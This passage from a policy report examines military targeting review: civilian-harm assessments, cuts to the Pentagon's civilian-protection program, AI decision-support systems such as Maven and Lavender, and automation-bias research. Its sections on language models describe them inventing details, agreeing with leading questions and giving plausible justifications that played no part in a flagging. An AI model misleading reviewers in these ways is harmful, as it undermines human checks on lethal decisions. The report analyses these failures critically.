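| 14:02 | The intelligence targeting officer places the hold and writes the question: "Is the radar still where the drone saw it?" | Held |
| 14:05 | The listening post confirms that 13:55 was the time of the signal | Held, because the conflict is real |
| 14:10 | Halfway warning: no sensor is on its way, so the operations officer diverts a drone | Held |
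| 14:15 | The drone finds a truck with a folded mast under a net | Held, because nobody can identify the truck |
| 14:18 | Time runs out | Strike blocked, question goes to the commander |
| 14:20 | The commander keeps the block and orders ten more minutes of watching | Suspected target |
| 14:27 | Two men raise the mast and start to drill a well | Dropped |

If the default had been to approve, the coordinates would have gone forward at 14:18. A fresh picture of a truck at that location would have seemed to confirm them. The first drone crew had probably mistaken the drilling rig for a radar, and the real radar was where the listening post had placed it.

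The truck could equally have been the radar and driven away at 14:20, leaving the command's own guns in danger until someone found it again. A faster check would reduce this risk of holding a target. The log records eight minutes between placing the hold and diverting a drone. If the officer who places a hold can also claim a sensor, the command will learn sooner what the target is, without having to decide just because time is short.

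### What reviewers look for after a strike

Damage assessment, which ends the targeting cycle, mainly covers the weapon's effect on the target. A missile that destroys exactly the building it was aimed at will be rated well, even if the building was a school. In a civilian-harm assessment, staff ask whether the strike probably killed or injured civilians, and how many. In a formal investigation, an appointed officer establishes how the harm happened and whether anyone broke the rules.

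The U.S. Army allows a unit to skip damage assessment on an important target if it accepts the risk of not knowing the effects. The unit may then face an enemy weapon that still works, and an undetected error that endangers civilians may be repeated in later strikes.

Poor record-keeping has much the same effect. The DoD Inspector General (2026) recounts its 2021 finding that Central Command had followed its targeting procedures before strikes but kept inconsistent files on civilian casualties. Without complete files, the command couldn't show that its subordinate units had followed policy, or learn from what had gone wrong.

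### How much harm the reviews find

The best recent comparison comes from the American air campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, from March to May 2025. The Pentagon sent its findings to Congress in August 2026, according to *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News, 2026). *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians last year* (Turan, 2026) and *Pentagon Review Confirms 153 Civilian Deaths From US Campaign Against Yemen Houthis* (Outlook India) give figures from a second independent group, the Yemen Data Project.

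| Who counted | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 153 | 243 |
| Yemen Data Project | at least 238 | 467 |
| Airwars | at least 258 | not given |

The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) gives a lower Airwars figure of at least 224, presumably from a different date or way of counting. The official total is thus 59 to 68 percent of the independent ones.

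All the deaths the Pentagon counted came from three strikes, and it was still assessing 15 other incidents. It counted 68 dead in a strike near Saada on April 28. ProPublica had reported at least 61 dead that month at a migrant detention center in northwestern Yemen, apparently in the same strike. The gap between the totals therefore probably comes mostly from strikes the Pentagon had not confirmed, rather than from low counts in the ones it had.

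The method probably misses some harm. Staff used American intelligence, imagery and public reports, without visiting the sites or interviewing anyone. They confirmed harm when they judged it "more likely than not". Under that standard, a strike on a remote house may stay unconfirmed just because nobody could see inside. An assessment form should have separate boxes for "we found no harm" and "we couldn't tell".

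By the spring, the official search for civilian casualties in Iran had barely started. The Intercept reports that in May, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, knew of one active investigation after 13,629 munitions had been used. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in the country, but Israel was also bombing Iran, so US forces may not have caused all of them. Fadel and Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, report that scores of incidents deserve at least a first review, and that sources attribute many of them to Israeli strikes. Even so, one investigation is very few when there are scores of credible reports.

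When Airwars tried to send Southern Command evidence of civilian casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, it learned that the command had no way to receive such evidence.

An inspector who has two separate lists of harmful strikes can estimate how many incidents are on neither. Suppose a command lists 30 incidents, an independent group lists 50, and 20 are on both lists. The group found 20 of the command's 30, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all incidents, the total is about

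50 ÷ (2/3) = 75

The command would then have found 40 percent of them, and 15 would be on neither list. This estimate works only if the lists are independent and every incident is equally easy to find. Usually both lists miss small strikes in remote places, and the Pentagon reads public reports, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. False reports raise it. The estimate is rough, but better than treating the official list as complete.

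### Turning findings into standards

A review's findings protect people only if they change what staff do before the next strike, and they often arrive late. Congress received the official account of the Yemen strikes more than 15 months after the campaign began, when the war on Iran was already under way. Officers may have learned lessons internally before then, but a current defense official told The Intercept that the Pentagon's civilian-protection center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the Yemen strikes.

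Other countries have waited longer. In 2015 a Dutch air strike on a car-bomb factory in Iraq set off a munitions depot and killed at least 70 civilians. The public did not learn that the Dutch were responsible until 2019, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*.

The DoD Inspector General recommended that the Joint Staff help commands "standardize and expedite" their use of past lessons, such as policies on positive identification. The Joint Staff's vice director asked for the word "expedite" to be removed, saying that the Joint Staff's five-phase process couldn't go faster without losing quality.

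That is a fair objection to rushing the full study, but it is a weak reason to delay a warning. If a command learns on Monday that it hit a school because of an old record, it can put a hold on every building with an equally old record by that evening. The full study can later confirm, narrow or end the hold.

### The American civilian-harm program

The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program was the Pentagon's largest attempt to connect findings with later targeting. It has roots in both parties' administrations. President Obama's 2016 executive order required the military to review incidents and take measures to reduce future harm. Congress required a department-wide policy during the first Trump administration, as Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict notes. The 2021 Kabul strike and a New York Times investigation then led Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to order an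 action plan.

The Defense Department released its plan to curb civilian harm in August 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. In *The New Defense Department Plan to Curb Civilian Harm*, Corn predicted that it would permanently change how the United States fights. Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law to provide training, research and data. By early 2025, nearly 200 people worked on the program, many of them inside the regional commands. Officials put the program's cost at about $80 million.

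Much of the work came before a strike. Staff mapped where civilians lived and moved, and checked and updated the no-strike list. They watched who entered and left a building to judge what it was, such as a headquarters or a school, and considered whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Some acted as a "red team", which challenged plans and looked for mistaken identifications.

The program also gave commanders a way to learn from errant strikes. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that Admiral Frank Bradley of the Joint Special Operations Command ordered "comprehensive lookbacks" at such strikes and used the findings to require changes. The account comes from Wes Bryant, who worked at the center and has since become a critic of the administration. In 2024 the Joint Staff updated eight doctrine publications, including JP 3-60, with lessons from the program.

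The plan had problems before it was cut. The DoD Inspector General found that hiring was slow and that the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. None of the plan's 11 objectives was complete by the end of September 2025, although most of the work on several was done by February 2025.

#### The cuts and the officers who objected

Early in 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the civilian protection program's staff, keeping a small office in Washington, and ending the program. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that nine chose the 65 percent cut, the mildest option, and two rejected all three. Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its posts and warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification".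 The Joint Staff also opposed abolition, while the Army's acting secretary supported it.

Hegseth never announced a formal decision, but officials told CBS News that the program lost roughly 90 percent of its personnel. About two dozen people remained, some part-time. The center went from 40 staff to nine. Central Command's team was down to one person when the war on Iran began, and later refilled a handful of posts. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a full team would have caught the error at Minab, but the work they describe includes the checks that were missing there.

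The administration gave several reasons. Hegseth wanted "maximum lethality" and fewer restrictive rules of engagement, and the Army called the program redundant. Other critics argued that the law of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate.

The redundancy argument has some basis, since other staff already kept no-strike lists and estimated collateral damage. But a second check is useful when it is independent of the first, and the program's database for recording harm had no equivalent. The Pentagon also weakened its own argument by telling Congress that the center duplicated work done elsewhere in the program, while describing the cuts in its 2026 budget request as "disestablishment of the program".

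The commanders asked to keep the program, which suggests it didn't slow strikes badly, since they would have been the first to complain if it had. They may also have wanted to protect their own staff, so their view isn't conclusive, but it is better evidence about hesitation than a general fear of oversight.

The department and its Inspector General disagree about whether the department is obeying the law. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, states that it kept its policies and continued to run the center. Its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told the Inspector General that the center complies with the law because it still has full-time staff. The DoD Inspector General replied that the law also assigns the center tasks. The abandoned database was meant to serve three of the center's nine legal purposes. The Inspector General's argument is stronger, because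 a center can have nine employees and still be unable to do its job.

The remaining staff have tried to do more with software. The center developed an AI assistant that, according to The Intercept, cut the time needed to assess the civilian surroundings by 97 percent in an Army exercise. At that rate, a ten-hour assessment would take 18 minutes and might be done while a target is held back. But the figure doesn't measure whether the assistant missed any civilians.

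#### A partial restoration

In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of the original number, ProPublica reports. The proposal would let regional commands rebuild their teams, and it would move the center from the Army to the Joint Staff, closer to the Navy and Air Force operations that now account for most strikes. Hegseth had not signed it by August 31, according to Fadel and Bowman.

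Congress may press harder on civilian harm. Both chambers' 2027 defense bills contain a provision on civilian-harm investigations, according to JINSA (2026), a Washington policy institute. In May, Representative Adam Smith told the Army's secretary that the department was breaking the law on civilian harm. Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

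A restored program should measure its results, which the old one never did. The Government Accountability Office recommended performance goals in 2024, and the Pentagon disagreed. As a result, nobody can say how many wrong targets the staff caught or how many good ones they delayed. Staff could begin to find out by keeping a simple log of each objection, recording the doubt, what the commander decided, how long it took, and what later evidence showed about the target.

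## What AI targeting systems produce, and how fast

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide. Its output may be a box around a truck in a drone video, a score next to a man's name, a numbered list, or a paragraph on why a building matters. A reviewer has to check each of these in a different way, even though all four can look equally finished on a screen.

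### Four kinds of output

A detection is a label on part of an image. Engineers train a computer-vision model on pictures labeled by people, and the model then draws boxes around similar shapes in new pictures. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, an unsigned review of a book on the Pentagon's AI program. The label "Military truck, 90%" means that part of the image resembles the trucks in the training set. It doesn't show who is driving or whether the army still owns the truck. The reviewer should look at the original image without the box, then get a view from another angle or sensor.

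A score is harder to check because there may be nothing to look at. Software might compare people's phone contacts and movements with those of known fighters and give one man 85 out of 100. He may be a fighter, a fighter's brother, or the electrician who services the fighters' building. The reviewer needs to see which facts raised the score and find evidence the software didn't use, because otherwise the check only repeats the calculation. The legal presumption that a person is a civilian still applies, and resembling a fighter is weak evidence against it.

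A ranked list reflects someone's priorities as well as the detections and scores. If the ranking gives weight to how soon an aircraft can arrive, a doubtful target near an airfield may rank above a clearly identified one farther away. First place therefore isn't evidence that a target was identified correctly. A reviewer should ask which factors raise a target's rank and sometimes look at what the list leaves out.

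The fourth kind of output is text written by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A summary can turn "a man carrying a long object" into "an armed man", or leave out the word "unconfirmed". To check a summary, a reviewer traces every factual sentence to an original report and strikes out any that have none. Written justifications need even more care, because a language model asked why the software flagged a building may give a plausible reason that played no part in the flagging.

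One nomination can pass through all four stages. Software may calculate scores from detections, and a language model may then summarize the ranked list of scores. The officer at the end of the process may see only the summary. The target folder should show which steps a machine performed.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir built to bring intelligence, planning and strike orders onto one map. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark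 friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A hurried user could assume that a target without a blue outline is cleared for attack, but the no-strike list may be incomplete.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. That was slow, but each handover gave another person a chance to notice a problem. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigor or judgment. Its evidence is about speed and staffing, so it supports only the claim that decisions are faster.

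Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026, gave Hendrix (2026) a more specific account in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Maven's developers counted six points in a decision cycle where people took part. With Maven, computers replace people at three of those points, and a person becomes a supervisor at another. A commander still makes the final decision to strike. Manson did this reporting in 2023 and 2024, so the division of work may have changed.

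Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Several feeds may carry the same observation, so the sources are not necessarily independent. AI does not produce everything on the map. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, said at the Council on Foreign Relations event *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that it is fair to ask how much of the system is AI and how much is ordinary matching and merging of data.

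The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025, 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official told a conference covered by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Many of these users may never handle a target, since Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. An inspector should ask how many users can nominate or approve a target, which is probably a much smaller number.

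#### What the language models do

Computer vision finds the targets in Maven's imagery, and language models speed up the steps that follow, as Manson explained in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). A former technology chief of the program told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time, interpret an enemy's intent and suggest courses of action. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, one tool answers questions about documents users upload, and another lets users work with assistants that can access their organization's information.

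In March 2026 Palantir also described feeding detections from another company's AI into Maven, where a software agent analyzed them. In a similar example with drone sensors, the agent then recommended next steps. Such a recommendation can contain errors from both the detection system and the agent, and the agent may be unable to detect the earlier errors.

The model in Maven has been Anthropic's Claude. Early in 2026, the company refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreements to supply models for classified networks, but when CSIS wrote, it was unclear which of them, if any, would replace Anthropic in Maven. A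 new model makes different mistakes, and summaries written in March and October may come from different models, so the file should include the model's name and version for the reviewer.

### What the large numbers count

The most quoted figure is a rise from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after Maven gained language models. It comes from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), whom Manson interviewed for the book. Sources that repeat it disagree about what it measures. GZERO Media (2026) write that the system could "process" that many targets, which might mean only that software opened and closed a file on each one. CSIS describe a fivefold gain in targeting speed, and *Point, click, destroy* says America can "identify and hit" 5,000 targets a day.

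Another figure changed as people repeated it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told the 2025 GEOINT Symposium that Army leaders wanted units to make "a thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets" (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Tom's Hardware attributes a different version to a later Whitworth speech, in which Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The first figure was a goal for human decisions, including decisions to dismiss targets, while the second describes how many recommendations a machine can already generate.

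Figures for targets struck are firmer. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days of the war. For Ukraine, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes daily figures from Manson's book.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 on some days, 267 on the busiest | Manson's book, via Kraus | Possible targets that a US Army corps passed to Ukraine |
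| 1,000 an hour | Whitworth | An Army goal for decisions, including dismissals |
| 1,000 a day, then 5,000 | Unnamed NGA official | Unclear: "process" or "identify and hit" |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | Central Command | Targets struck in Iran |
| 13,000 in 38 days | White House | Targets struck in Iran |

The last row works out to about 340 targets a day, far below 5,000. AI didn't find all of these, since many came from existing lists. A reviewer would learn much more from the number of targets Maven proposed in Iran and the number of those that people rejected, but neither is public.

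Comparisons with earlier wars appear to conflict. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. NPR's host, in a transcript kept by Stealth Edit Watch, put the same day at nearly double the scale of the opening campaign against Iraq in 2003. Both can be right only if CSIS's comparison refers to just one kind of target.

Whitworth also said that 20 people using Maven matched or exceeded the American cell for time-critical targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 people and is often considered the most efficient in US military history, but it is a poor benchmark for getting the target right, because all 50 of the quick strikes on Iraqi leaders in that war missed the person they were meant for.

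### Intelligence that no person has touched

In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA was circulating some intelligence products without human involvement, labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands': NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* reports that the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine analyzed the image, distributed the product, or both. Software also fills in the matrix. NGA would not release an image of the label.

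The label is a good idea because a machine's identification of an object needs different checks from a report that a machine only transmitted. But it gives no protection if an analyst copies the finding into a target folder without the label, because the finding may then look like an NGA analyst's judgment.

NGA's new director, Lieutenant General Michelle Bredenkamp, presented a plan built around AI in May 2026, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Director Focused On AI Support for Mission, Transformation, And Workforce*. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports on a June talk by Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who helps run the agency's operations. He said computer vision goes through an image first and helps the analyst choose what to look at, and the analyst then works out what it means. Baker's account doesn't show what share of products is now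 produced without an analyst, but a legislator's staff could ask the agency.

The analysts' observations go back into the AI systems to improve them, so if analysts in a hurry accept a wrong label, the next version of the model may learn to make the same mistake.

### Other users

The corps that tested Maven for the US Army also used it to help Ukraine from 2022. It sent the Ukrainians "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid suggesting that Americans were picking targets. These often included a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location, so the Ukrainians still had to do part of the identification.

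NATO bought its own version in the spring of 2025. *The world this wiki*, a personal collection of news notes, quotes a European general on going from ten targets a day to 300, with hopes of reaching 3,000. The quotation is second-hand and doesn't define a target either. In September 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir that includes work on targeting.

How much these systems automate depends on the customer. Rozouvan's *Special Report* for the defense publisher Janes cites Palantir's head of UK defense work as saying that a military can automate targeting as far as it wants within the law, with a person still involved. In one example, the software sent a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Reviewers of such a strike should ask what the pilot could see besides the coordinates.

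### Precision, recall and calibration

A targeting system's accuracy can be measured in several ways. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are missile launchers. It flags 60 as launchers, and 40 of those are correct.

- Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers: 40 ÷ 60, or 67 percent.
- Recall is the share of launchers that the program flagged: 40 ÷ 50, or 80 percent.

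The program made 30 mistakes (20 false alarms and 10 missed launchers), so it classified 97 percent of the vehicles correctly. A vendor could truthfully advertise "97 percent accuracy" even though one in three flagged vehicles is not a launcher. A program that never flagged anything would be 95 percent accurate.

A program with low recall misses launchers, which mainly endangers the side using it, while low precision endangers people in vehicles that the program mistakes for launchers. Programs usually have a threshold that trades recall against precision, and raising it tends to reduce false alarms but increase missed launchers. The commander should know who set the threshold and why.

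The same program's precision also varies with how common launchers are in an area. In a district with only 5 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, at the same rates, it would find 4 of them and raise about 21 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 16 percent. A precision figure from a test range full of launchers may therefore be useless in a town with hardly any.

Calibration means that the program's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it rates 20 vehicles as 90 percent likely to be launchers, about 18 should be launchers. If only 12 are, the correct figure is 60 percent. The program's number is still useful for sorting, but an officer who takes it literally will accept a 40 percent risk of error instead of the intended 10 percent.

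### Gospel and Lavender

Two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on two targeting systems used in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender scores people for likely membership of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The report on Lavender, published in April 2024, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the system marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

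The Israeli military disputed this in a statement to The Guardian. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Both accounts may be accurate, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. A database can also work as a target list if people treat it as one. Logs showing when an analyst opened each file, what else they consulted and when they approved it would resolve most of the disagreement, but none are public. The officers described checking only that the target was a man, which couldn't have caught the most likely mistake, marking the wrong man.

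Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the CFR audience that reporting puts the error rate of strikes using these systems at about 10 percent. The original claim was about names rather than strikes. According to the officers, staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about the person's affiliation 90 percent of the time. That precision figure doesn't account for correctly marked people who were elsewhere when the bomb fell, or for anyone nearby. It also relies on the judgment of the people who checked the sample, who may have used some of the same intelligence as Lavender.

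If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such affiliation. People correctly identified as affiliated could still have very different roles. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, distinguished a senior Hamas official from someone who runs errands, and said faster targeting makes it harder to keep to such principles.

Feldstein called Gospel and Lavender similar to Maven. All three produce many nominations for quick review, but Lavender scores people from data, which is a different task from recognizing a tank, as Maven does, so Lavender's error rate is not a valid estimate of Maven's.

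### How the outputs go wrong

Software processes old records the same way as new ones, which is how the school in Minab could appear among recommended targets under a classification that was years out of date. Missing data can be just as dangerous. Hendrix and Manson discussed a 2001 strike in Afghanistan, long before Maven, in which a targeting device's battery ran out. When the device restarted, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the American team. A reviewer should find out whether the software shows a blank, a warning, or a value that looks real when data is missing.

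Models make more errors in surroundings that their training images didn't include. When Maven's first algorithms were used in Somalia in 2017, they marked nearly everything, and the marks flickered on and off because the algorithms processed each video frame separately. In early 2022 the algorithms weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, so engineers retrained them overnight on new satellite images, according to Manson (Bateman and Manson). In later trials at sea, spray on a drone boat's lens could make an algorithm lose the ship it was following.

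AI models can be retrained much faster than human analysts, which is an advantage. But test results for the old version don't carry over to the new one, which may have become worse at something nobody tested. Even without retraining, a model becomes less reliable as the enemy repaints its trucks or the seasons change (drift), and its confidence scores may not fall along with its accuracy. A command can watch for this by checking a random sample of detections every week and comparing the stated confidence with the share that were right.

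Language models add their own errors because they sometimes invent details and tend to agree with the person asking. Asked "Why is this building a headquarters?", a model may list reasons even if the building is a bakery. A safer question is "What is this building, and what suggests otherwise?" The investigator should ask for the question as well as the answer, because a leading question may explain why a summary sounds confident. According to GZERO Media, the US military knows about these weaknesses but doesn't yet have sufficient fixes for any of them.

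Repeated errors should worry a reviewer most. An analyst who mistakes a drilling rig for a radar, as the drone crew did in the earlier notional case, makes one mistake, but a model that misclassifies the rig the same way will do so at every similar rig in the country. If there are 40, the command may receive 40 nominations in a morning, all with high confidence. They will seem to support one another, and a language model used to find patterns might describe them as a new air defense network.

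When staff find a wrong target caused by human error, they can correct the file and perhaps talk to the analyst. If a model made the error, it may have repeated it elsewhere, so staff should hold every nomination of the same type from the same version of the model until someone knows how far the problem extends. They can only do that if each nomination records the version that produced it. If the same error appears in 40 nominations, catching it once can stop all 40 strikes.

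### How little is known about accuracy

Few accuracy figures are public, and most are old or vague. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, a precision below 50 percent. In 2024 Manson reported in Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven could do so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Those numbers predate much of Maven's development. They also appear to be closer to recall than precision, so they don't show how often Maven mistook something else for a tank.

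NGA has since made the much stronger claim, on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, that Maven's models have improved to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The page gives no figures for this claim, and human performance varies a great deal. A model might outperform a tired analyst in the sixth hour of watching video but not a specialist with a good photograph. By May 2025, NGA had accredited two AI models under a new standards program. An investigator should ask whether the model behind a particular nomination was one of them, and request the test results that supported its accreditation.

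Feldstein knew of no error rate for Iran and said that it was either classified or nobody had calculated it. In 2025, Whitworth offered a measure of progress based on the time the models take to reach a conclusion, which had fallen by 80 percent in a year. Speed matters when a launcher is about to move, but this figure doesn't measure whether the models identify launchers correctly.

Supporters of these systems rightly reply that people make terrible mistakes too. In Somalia, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed. One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if AI had been added to drone cameras sooner. This is partly plausible, since software might well have detected the child on the video. It is less likely that it would have ruled out the driver as a threat, because the observers' main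 mistake was misinterpreting his actions.

Shanahan thinks people sometimes hold machines to a higher standard than humans, and wants the military to compare how people alone, machines alone, and the two together performed after a war. For that comparison to be useful, the military should report each result with the type of target, the terrain, the model version, the number of cases, and who decided what the right answer was. It could already do much of this for Iran, using the 13,000 targets it struck and whatever nominations its staff turned down.

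## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

No military has published the comparison that Shanahan wants. The limited evidence on human review comes from experiments, a few accidents, and other professions that check machine output, such as medicine.

The value of a check depends on what share of wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects and what share of right ones. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones approves 850, and 4.7 percent of those are wrong, down from 10 percent. A reviewer who rejects 150 at random also approves 850, but about 10 percent of those are still wrong. Because both reviewers have the same approval rate, a command's approval rate alone is not evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

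Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes reviewers reject fewer wrong recommendations. It causes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, such as by approving a bakery van as a target because software has marked it as a launcher. It also causes errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine gave no warning. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence risked this second kind of error.

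### Experiments on military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

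People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make staff trust AI more.

Changing an answer was sometimes right, since the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance. Taking the advice would not make someone who was guessing less accurate on average, so the experiment is better evidence of reliance on AI than of failure to catch errors.

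Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the answer from the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the public group.

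Both figures probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. They appear to include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to abandon. If participants' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds (77 percent of the time for cadets and 52 percent for the public), wrong advice overturned about 10 percent of the cadets' right answers and 35 percent of the public's. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

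Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study can't establish that. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later than the public did. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for AI knowledge and practice scores, so something else about the cadets helped, possibly their training, their selection or how seriously they took the task.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, then participants answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

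When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answers 58 percent of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67 percent of the time. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. The robot had told all participants that it could be wrong. When it happened to agree, participants who kept their answers became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

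The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, which probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of results. Participants who changed their answers had also been less confident to begin with, averaging 49 out of 100 in the first experiment, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. A reviewer who can't see the original evidence is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants and will find it hard to disagree. The researchers stress that their task did not model real military procedures, so the 58 and 67 percent figures aren't estimates for a targeting cell.

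### The Patriot cases of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and, days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. In both cases the system had misidentified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft. An error in the automated aid started a chain of human and machine failures, and the organizational practice of relying on the automated settings by default made this worse.

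The army had made trusting the machine the normal procedure, so bias among the crews is only part of the explanation. An operator whose unit normally leaves the system on automatic, and who believes a missile is seconds away, has little chance to discover that it is an aircraft, though better individual judgment might have helped. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction between individual and institutional failure for newer systems. They hold senior commanders at fault if staff are under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves.

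### The Air Force trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI tools in a series of short trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers watch air battle managers at work, write software for one part of the job, and compare crews with and without it. After the first trial an Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense that the software's errors were "on par with human error". The next two produced more striking figures:

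| Trial | Job | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Match a weapon system to a target | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| September 2025 | Plan a course of action | 48% of plans viable, in about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tools, in under a minute |

The July figures come from Major General Robert Claude, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Claude added that some of the software's options weren't viable because they ignored bad weather. The September figures come from Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account that gives no sample size. The September figures compare the best tools with typical human performance, in a scenario that Air Force training doesn't usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform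 human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The crews might have done better on a familiar problem. Even so, with a gap of 49 points, it would be foolish to assume that experienced people plan better than current software.

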